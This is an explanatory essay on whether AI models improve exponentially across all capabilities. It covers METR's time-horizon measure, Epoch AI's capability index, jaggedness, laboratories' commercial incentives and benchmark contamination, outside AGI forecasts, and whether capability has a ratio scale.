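# Can AI Models Be Expected to Improve Exponentially Across All Capabilities at Once?

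## What the claim says and how AI progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are programs that acquire their abilities through training on large amounts of data. The best known are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which write text and computer code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks on their own. Developers release new models every few months, and researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is.

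Since March 2025, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, has charted the length of software tasks that successive AI models can complete, which has grown exponentially. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the chart with convincing many people that AI overall is advancing exponentially, and mentions that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the chart does not measure progress across all AI capabilities.

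### Four claims in one

The sentence "AI models improve exponentially across all capabilities at once" can mean at least four things, listed here roughly from weak to strong:

1. Every capability improves.
2. Every capability improves exponentially.
3. Every capability improves at the same exponential rate.
4. Every capability reaches human level at about the same time.

Exponential growth means growth by a constant factor in each equal period. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, its doubling time is *d* months, and after *t* months it is 2^(t/d) times its starting value. Exponential growth can be slow; savings at 1% annual interest take about 70 years to double. In everyday speech, "exponential" tends to mean "very fast", which probably causes much of the confusion about AI progress.

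All capabilities could improve exponentially and still improve at very different rates. If one skill doubles every 4 months and another every 20 months, then over three years the first grows 512-fold (nine doublings) and the second about 3.5-fold (1.8 doublings). If they started level, the first would then be almost 150 times the second, and that ratio would keep doubling every five months.

Rates this far apart occur in the data. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of about 3 months for problems in the style of an American school mathematics contest and about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. METR found no domain in its sample where growth was clearly slower than exponential. Taken at face value, these results support exponential growth in each domain covered but contradict the idea that all domains improve at the same rate.

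Skills that improve at the same rate would still not reach human level at the same time unless they all started equally far from it. Suppose two skills both double every four months, but one starts 64 times further below human level. It needs six more doublings, so it arrives two years later. For both to arrive together, the one that starts further behind would have to improve faster.

### Exponential curves and S-shaped curves

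Many things that grow exponentially for a while stop doing so. An S-shaped, or logistic, curve describes the usual pattern: growth starts out nearly exponential, passes an inflection point and levels off below a ceiling. Its formula is

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed and *m* is the date of the inflection point, at which the curve has reached half of *L*. Long before *m*, the exponential term in the denominator is huge and the 1 next to it hardly matters. Drop the 1, and what remains is L·e^(k(t − m)), a pure exponential.

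A logistic curve stays close to a pure exponential early on. When the logistic curve is at 1% of its ceiling, the exponential is at 1.01%. When the logistic curve is at 10%, the exponential is at 11.1%, and noisy data would easily hide the difference. At the inflection point, where the logistic curve reaches half its ceiling, the exponential is twice as high. The exponential doubles about 3.2 times between the 10% mark and the inflection point, which takes roughly a year if it doubles every four months.

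A good exponential fit to past data therefore cannot rule out a later slowdown. Predicting the ceiling from the early part of the curve is just as hard. In the questions and answers for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic trend to its chart. It had seen no sign of slowing, and with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data lead to very different predicted ceilings.

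Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly cannot double its score. As the top scores approach the maximum, the benchmark reaches saturation, meaning that it no longer separates the models. A benchmark also cannot separate models that all score near zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each problem: GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score near the top of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading. Benchmarks now often saturate within months or a few years of their release, so any single one is poorly suited to tracking progress over a long period. Two measures are designed to avoid this problem.

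### The time horizon

METR expresses ability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, and METR has since enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four file names belongs to a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a script to do it, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program for testing trading strategies takes 8 hours.

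METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no valid timing, which Nguyen and Fithian put at 29% of the tasks, an expert's value fills the gap. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and a scoring program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task:

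P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and METR estimates *h* and *β* for each model. If a task takes a person exactly *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Nguyen and Fithian give it as about 4 minutes for GPT-4. The slope *β* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR gives an average *β* of roughly 0.6 on the software tasks, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success to about 55% of what they were.

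A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 has about a 23% chance of completing a task that takes a person 4 hours. Four hours is two doublings above one hour, so the term in brackets is −2. Multiplying by the slope gives −1.2, and σ(−1.2) is about 0.23. The table adds other task lengths and a second model with twice the horizon.

| Task length for a person | Success with a 60-minute horizon | Success with a 120-minute horizon |
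|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 65% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 23% |

Doubling the horizon shifts the curve along by one row and adds at most 15 percentage points on any task. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) warns that a doubled horizon does not double the degree of automation either. Its reason is that an AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, each of which takes more labour to fix.

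The same curve yields horizons at other levels of reliability. For 80% success the odds must be 4 to 1, so the expression inside σ must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, and 60 minutes halved 2.3 times is about 12 minutes. That agrees with Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. Extended to 99%, the formula would leave our one-hour model with a horizon of about 18 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, since measuring them properly would take many more tasks, and very short ones. (The value of *β* depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms in place of base 2, as one may read the formulas in a March note by METR (2026) on its modelling assumptions, the identical curve has a slope of about 0.87.)

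A "time horizon" refers to how long a task takes a person, and AI models usually finish much sooner. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance on each task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison were new to the work, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. Someone who already knows the project is often far quicker, so a task that sets an eight-hour horizon would often take an experienced employee much less than a day.

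Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum, but METR's set of tasks limits how long a horizon it can measure. In February, METR (2026) described even its enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and its chart now carries a notice that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. The 2025 paper estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

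Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, instead uses a measure with no natural unit. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, 41 in Epoch AI's overview, into a single number per model. Models do not all need to be tested on every benchmark. If two models share one benchmark, and one of them shares a different benchmark with a third model, all three can be compared through these overlaps.

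Ho and colleagues, who published the method, start from this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which is large when its questions are all about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted all the values together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They did not use release dates or data on how long tasks take people.

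The equation has the same form as METR's, but METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, while Epoch AI infers it from which models get which scores. Nguyen and Fithian explain that doing without an outside unit such as time lets the index combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

The scale's numbers are partly arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every *C* and *D* leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65, so the equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. On a harder benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.1, it would predict 38% and 63%. The same gain in capability adds 10 points on the easier benchmark and 25 on the harder one because the easier one is closer to saturation.

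Epoch AI scaled its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum score, and Epoch AI intends a gain from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Linear growth on the index would therefore be exponential growth in the time horizon, so whether progress is called exponential depends on the choice of scale as well as on the models.

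Another limitation matters more for the claim about all capabilities. The equation gives each model a single number, *C*, for its overall ability. Ho and colleagues say outright that one number cannot sum up what a model can do, but they defend the assumption as the simplest one to try. It works well enough for many purposes, but one cannot tell from a rising *C* whether the abilities behind it are rising together. Epoch AI also publishes indices for particular domains. In its example, a model scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall, which means that it does as well on mathematics as one would expect of a generally stronger model, and less well elsewhere.

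### Jaggedness

The usual word for such unevenness is jaggedness. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces "jagged intelligence" to a July 2024 message by Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. The phrase "jagged technological frontier" had already appeared in a 2023 paper on office workers who used AI. Karpathy wanted a name for the odd fact that the best models could solve complex mathematical problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. He contrasted the models with people, whose abilities "improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood" (quoted in The Indian Express). The belief that AI improves in all respects at once may come partly from this picture of how people develop.

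People are uneven too, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as jagged to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. The measure subtracts the human average from the model's score on a task, then divides the result by the human standard deviation, the typical spread of people's scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 2.0 standard deviations above the average of human experts on a mathematics contest and 1.0 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles.

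Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, stood at 2.3 in mathematics and 0.5 on the puzzles. The profile became smoother because the model improved by 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles but only 0.3 in mathematics. Some of that difference arose because the older model already scored 13.2 out of 15 on the contest, which left little room to improve. Two tasks are also too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only as a worked example. Still, the example shows that gaps between skills can shrink without the skills improving at the same rate. "Human level" also means different things in the two figures, since the contest figure compares the model with experts and the puzzle figure compares it with ordinary people.

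### When an expectation is credible

A steep trend alone is not enough to expect exponential improvement across all capabilities. The expectation should rest on a measured trend in the capabilities it covers, and it needs a reason why whatever drove that trend will continue to drive it. The case is much stronger if similar past forecasts have come true.

Ho and colleagues' extrapolation shows that a forecast can meet some of these requirements but not others. They found that frontier capability had risen by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They extended this trend three years, to October 2028, and called the result naive because the calculation leaves out the causes of the trend. Progress could slow if computing power grows more slowly, or speed up if AI systems accelerate AI research.

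Ho and colleagues also asked how the method would have done in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They picked that date because it was about the worst for the method. A straight-line forecast from then would have been slightly too low for the following year, which is a decent result, though the test was made in hindsight and covers a single year. The miss probably came from a change in how developers built the models, which a trend line alone cannot anticipate. The test also covered only one index. A forecast about every capability would have to pass the same test separately for software, driving and each of the others.

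## What laboratories and forecasters say, and what laboratories gain by it

Some of the best-known forecasts of AI progress come from the people who run the laboratories. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both emphasize exponential growth in their essays, but they mean different things by it.

### What laboratory leaders claim

In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) writes that the intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly computing power and data. On this account, exponential growth in resources produces linear growth in intelligence. If each tenfold increase in resources adds one step of intelligence, a company that multiplies its resources by ten every two years gains one step every two years, or three steps from a thousandfold increase over six years.

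Altman does expect prices and economic value to change exponentially. He says the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and he calls the value of linear gains in intelligence "super-exponential". He also expects AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to be great at some things and "surprisingly bad at others". So he predicts broad improvement, but not exponential growth in every ability.

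Scaling laws are the observed regularities that link a model's performance to the computing power behind it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that they predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities". Taken literally, that contradicts Altman. The two men may well agree on the facts but have different units in mind, just as linear growth on Epoch AI's index can accompany exponential growth in the time horizon. Neither essay gives a unit for intelligence, so readers cannot tell whether they disagree.

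After describing four years of progress in programming, Amodei says that AI has made "similar gains" in biology, physics, mathematics, finance, law, translation and many other fields. He gives no growth rates for these fields, so "similar" could mean that they share a doubling time, or only that the gains were large in all of them.

Amodei's remarks about human-level AI are bolder still. In January, as Semafor reported, he wrote that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything". In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the exponential had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two. The episode's title attributes to him the claim that we are near the end of the exponential. According to SmarterX's *Anthropic's CEO Says We're Near "the End of the Exponential"* (2026), he meant that AI was close to passing every test pegged to human ability, not that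 progress was slowing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI is surpassing people "in domain after domain", which describes a sequence. This is compatible with his January claim if AI overtakes people in one ability after another and soon reaches the last.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, makes the strongest claim of uniform progress. They write that every capability Anthropic can measure "has so far followed the same curve", and that the curve has not yet bent, which is why they think progress is unlikely to stall. However, Anthropic mostly measures programming and AI research. The report's evidence consists of METR's time horizon, two benchmarks based on computer code, and records of work inside the company. It includes no measurements for law, medicine or driving.

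Even within that range the speeds differ. When Anthropic asked its models to make a piece of training code run faster, the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold to 52-fold in eleven months. It therefore doubled roughly every 2.7 months, whereas Anthropic says the time horizon doubles every four. "The same curve" can therefore only mean the same general shape. Favaro and Clark also report that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, and they acknowledge that their exponentials may turn out to be S-shaped curves.

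OpenAI was more guarded in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025). It described AI systems as "still spikey", with serious weaknesses, and noted that their strengths and weaknesses are very different from those of people. It reported rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, from seconds to more than an hour, but made this claim only about software engineering.

None of these texts claims that all abilities grow exponentially at the same rate. Anthropic comes closest to claiming this, but only about the abilities it measures. A reader who forgets that restriction will think Anthropic made the claim about all abilities.

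### What laboratories gain from a steep curve

Critics suspect a commercial motive behind such statements. *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, in Tom's Hardware, asked whether the June report was more "marketing hype and bluster", and took its real message to be that Anthropic needs more computing power. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that some readers took Amodei's September essay, which called for slower development, for a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale. Alberto chose to take the essay at face value.

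A lot of money is at stake. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after its initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called the IPO a record. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reports that the company raised another $26 billion in a private sale to companies including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

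Such a price makes sense only if investors expect much more growth. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports from the company's filing that revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier. By the end of October, revenue was running at $81 billion a year, so investors paid 18 to 19 times that amount. Yet Mint also reports a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, and Goldman Sachs analysts cited there do not expect Anthropic to generate positive annual free cash flow until 2030. An investor who thought the models were about to stop improving would have little reason to wait that long.

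The founders have personal fortunes at stake too. According to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), Anthropic's seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price. That implies they hold about $140 billion together and would keep $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. The pledge greatly reduces their potential gain, but they would still have an interest in a high share price, which would also benefit the charities they give to.

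OpenAI has similar reasons to impress investors. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* mentions reports that OpenAI may list its shares as early as 2027. Altman's essay includes an argument for investment. Given the value of rising intelligence, he sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon.

Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of its reputation for responsible practices. He also thinks the company influences its competitors more when it is ahead of them. Anthropic therefore benefits from looking both careful and advanced, and warning about fast progress helps it look like both.

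Not all policy incentives favour exaggeration. With his June essay, Amodei announced legislative proposals, including compulsory testing of the largest models, that Anthropic intends to back with substantial money. Faster progress makes such rules look more urgent. Critics of regulatory capture suspect that large companies favour rules that smaller rivals can less easily afford, and Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that people accuse Anthropic of this. By contrast, OpenAI argued in November 2025 that nearly all uses of AI at its then-current level should face minimal additional regulation. A company that wants light regulation has a reason to make its present models sound manageable.

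Laboratories also give public-spirited reasons for publishing such material. OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people need to understand where frontier AI is heading to have a say in it. The company can believe this and also benefit from the publicity.

Overestimating progress can also be expensive for a laboratory, because it has to order computing power long before the revenue arrives. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said he was holding back on this spending because even a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic. He was not prepared to stake the company on his most optimistic forecast, though his doubt may concern how soon customers will pay rather than how soon the models will improve.

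### How a display of progress can flatter

A laboratory can make progress look steeper or more general than it is without inventing results, most easily by choosing which benchmarks to show. A chart of benchmarks that models have just taken from low scores to saturation will look dramatic. Anthropic cites two of this kind. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, scores went from the low single digits to saturation in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether it can reproduce published research from the original code and data, they went from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months. Both suit the subject of Anthropic's report, AI research, and nothing suggests that Anthropic searched for the steepest curves. But they cannot show how models are doing on benchmarks that are not yet saturated.

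Training can also raise a model's test score more than it improves the ability the test is meant to measure. Public test problems, sometimes with their solutions, end up in training data, and a model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. Developers can also train a model on many tasks that closely resemble a benchmark, which gives it real skill at those tasks but may not improve it at other kinds.

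In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used selection of 500 SWE-bench problems, and withdrew its support for the benchmark. It found signs that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training and memorised them. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly, without knowing what the faulty tests required, would therefore probably score about 84%, and a much higher score would suggest luck or memorisation. OpenAI has since also withdrawn its support for SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type.

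Another choice is the harness, the software that passes a model its task, carries out its actions and manages what it remembers. The harness can greatly affect a model's score, as results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark show. The benchmark is a set of small interactive environments in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

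Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July, so the best score either doubled in six weeks or more than tripled, depending on the harness. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, while OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The higher score measures what the model and a harness suited to it can do together. It is legitimate, because customers who use the model with OpenAI's software benefit from that software too. But plotting it on the same curve as scores from the standard harness would attribute to the model an improvement that came from the software. Even 62.7% is far above the best score when the benchmark was released in March, which was 0.5%.

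### Evidence against the charge

Laboratories do not always act as if their only aim were to show exponential improvement. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified cast doubt on scores that the company had used to advertise its models. But by then OpenAI had little to lose by withdrawing from the benchmark, since the leading models had nearly saturated it and its faulty tests were holding scores down. OpenAI's admission that models had seen the problems is better evidence of candour than the withdrawal.

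In its system card of September 2026, which reports its tests of a model, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI. The finding was awkward for the company because investors who hoped that AI would soon speed up its own development would have preferred the opposite result. Anthropic published the finding about two months before its shares went on sale.

In a September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and argued that laboratories must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed and promised to admit independent evaluators to OpenAI, as Anthropic had done, and that Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right". These calls for a slowdown are weak evidence that laboratories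 aren't hyping their models, because a warning that a product is becoming dangerously powerful also advertises its power.

Anthropic later went beyond statements and made decisions that slow its own model development. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027 at the earliest. The company has also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than a hundred others to follow. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei may lengthen this waiting period.

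Such a costly delay suggests that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about the speed of progress, though they could still be wrong. The announcement still has commercial effects. In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helped it build faster. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News.

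### What a motive proves

A laboratory's motive to exaggerate makes its statements less informative, though they may still be true. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that some ability is growing exponentially, and a laboratory then announces that it is. If the laboratory would announce this 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, your estimate should rise to 90%. If the laboratory has a strong motive to exaggerate, and would announce this 95% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, your estimate should rise only to 54%.

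So the motive removes most of the reason to believe the announcement. It gives no reason to put the probability of growth below 50%, because even a laboratory with this motive is a little more likely to announce growth when there is growth. The motive alone therefore doesn't show that progress is slow. Showing that would require evidence about the models themselves.

A laboratory's motive also matters less when outsiders can check its claim. METR runs the tasks behind its time horizons itself, so those figures do not depend on a laboratory's word, whereas Anthropic's figures on its own code largely do. Selective reporting is harder to deal with than false statements, because a laboratory can publish only correct numbers and still withhold the disappointing ones. Outsiders can guard against this by settling on the benchmarks and the harness before a model comes out, then reporting every result.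 A laboratory's admissions against its own interest, such as OpenAI's remark about "spikey" systems, need less checking than claims in its favor.

### What outside forecasters expect

People who don't need to raise money for a laboratory disagree widely about the future of AI. Many of their forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as a system that can do most mental work as well as people can. The predicted dates depend heavily on what a forecaster requires a system to do to count as AGI, as the following median forecasts from 2026 show.

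| Forecast | What AI has to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes set tests in conversation, language understanding, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder conversation test and tests of knowledge and programming, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
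| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

Anyone can make forecasts on the website Metaculus, and each of its two questions had attracted about 1,800 or 1,900 people by July. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction. The survey's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance.

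The two Metaculus dates are just over four years apart. They come from the same platform at the same time, so most of that gap probably reflects what the questions require, and the harder one includes a physical task. The institute's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their medians differ by only three years. Between the later Metaculus date and the institute's dates lie another 15 to 18 years. Some of that must come from the word "every", since a single stubborn occupation is enough to delay the date. But the institute also asked different people, so the table cannot tell us how much. (Medians hide a lot of disagreement within each group, too.)

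At the fast end of the forecasts, the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, reported in April that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. That trend is in software tasks, so it supports forecasts about automating programming far more directly than forecasts about every office job. Amodei expects what he calls powerful AI after another year or two of scaling, much earlier than the institute's panel expects AI to master every non-physical occupation.

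The best-known sceptics doubt different things. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects the rate of progress to slow appreciably from 2027 onwards. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that the present method can reach human-level intelligence and calls large language models "not a viable path" to it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that GPT-6 Astra amounts to AGI. All three could be right even if the time horizon has grown exponentially so far.

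### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of performance on well-defined tests have often been too low. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal-level results in July 2025. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its current panel is also substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason for caution about the 2050 date, although experts can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right that some occupations will take decades.

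Laboratory leaders have made errors in both directions. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic measured a share of more than 80% in its own codebase, where the figure is probably unusually high. Anthropic considers its method conservative, and its leaders put the share at 90% or more, but the prediction was clearly too early for programming in general.

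OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that AI would soon manage tasks that take a person days or weeks. By May 2026, METR had put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about two working days, so the forecast for tasks that take days came true for software within about six months. OpenAI also expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026. In September it claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow equations. If mathematicians confirm that result, it will be a much larger discovery than OpenAI forecast.

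These are only a handful of cases, and people tend to remember the most striking ones. Here, forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, where a test or proof can verify the result, while Amodei overestimated how quickly programmers everywhere would hand their work to AI. The same person can underestimate one ability and still be too optimistic about a broader change that depends on it.

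## Whether capability has a scale on which growth can be exponential

The best models' scores on Epoch AI's index have risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. METR's time horizons curve steeply upwards over the same period. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that charts of the two measures are essentially the same picture with a differently stretched vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself. If that is right, whether "AI capability" grows exponentially depends largely on the unit chosen to measure it.

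### What exponential growth requires of a scale

The finishing order of a race is an ordinal scale. It shows that the winner beat the runner-up, but not by how much. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, which has equal steps but a zero set by convention. Seconds, kilograms and kelvins form ratio scales, which have equal steps and a true zero, so 20 kilograms is twice 10 kilograms.

Exponential growth makes sense only on a ratio scale, because it involves repeated multiplication. Temperatures of 10, 20, 40 and 80°C appear to double at each step, but in Fahrenheit they are 50, 68, 104 and 176, and no step is a doubling. In both units, each rise is twice as large as the one before, so an interval scale is enough to distinguish a straight line from an upward curve. Even that distinction is lost on an ordinal scale, because you may stretch the scale in any way that keeps the order, and some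 stretches turn a straight line into an exponential.

To say that every capability improves, you only need to be able to rank performance on each one from worse to better. That is also enough to say that all capabilities reach human level together, since this depends only on when models overtake people at each one. But to say that capabilities improve exponentially, or at the same exponential rate, you need a ratio scale for each.

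### The argument against a scale of capability

Lewis's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To say how fast capability is growing, one has to compare the sizes of improvements. That takes at least an interval scale, and talk of doubling takes a ratio scale.
2. Nobody measures capability directly. A test score is a sign of how well a model answers that kind of question, which in turn is a sign of the broader ability people care about.
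3. Rankings can survive loose links in this chain, but sizes survive only if both links are nearly exact.
4. Every existing measure of AI has at least one loose link.
5. The measures can therefore show that one model is more capable than another, but not how much more capable.

The third premise is easy to accept when applied to people. If you score 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and your friend scores 4, you are probably better at mathematics, but nobody would conclude that you are 50% better. A sprinter's time, by contrast, measures almost exactly what we mean by being fast, so someone who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. Speed also helps in football, but running 10% faster doesn't make a footballer 10% better.

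The fourth premise needs checking measure by measure.

### Percentages, ratings and prediction errors

A benchmark percentage is a valid ratio scale for the number of questions answered correctly, but the value of an extra percentage point varies greatly. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it is almost never wrong, with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs, which would be transformative even at a low success rate. Progress also looks different depending on whether one counts successes or errors. A model that goes from 90% to 99% to 99.9% gains 9 points and then 0.9, but its error rate falls tenfold both times.

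In the Elo rating system, best known from chess, the difference between two players' ratings determines their odds of winning. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of games, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Ratings are a logarithmic measure of an underlying "strength", which has a true zero, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any given opponent. A player who gains 100 points every year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in strength, by a factor of 1.78 a year.

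One can also rate AI models this way, by counting how often each gives the better answer. But the odds of winning depend on how small a difference the contest can detect. In Lewis's example, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50% will choose her little more often than Bob. Likewise, a model that beats another on a coding test 999 times in 1,000 isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

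Prediction loss measures how well a language model predicts the next piece of a text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next, averaged over many predictions. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one quarter gives a loss of 2 and a probability of one half gives a loss of 1. The scale has a true zero, which means complete certainty in the right answer. But loss is only loosely connected to capability. Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which has natural units and correlates weakly with intelligence, though people don't generally take reacting twice as fast to mean being twice as intelligent.

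### The link function behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI's intervals come from its link function, the logistic curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score. Because of that curve, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%.

A different link function would give different intervals. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the first gain would be more than three times the second. The data hardly favour either function. In a comparison that Lewis cites from the index's original paper, the logistic function explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the clipped straight line 86.8%. Ho and colleagues began from the idea that scores rise roughly linearly with capability until a benchmark becomes too easy, and chose the logistic curve as a smooth version of that pattern.

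The choice of link function matters little for the overall trend, as Lewis concedes. The index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models, so changing the function mostly alters the gaps between particular models. The high correlation also shows that the ranking alone contains much of the information in the index.

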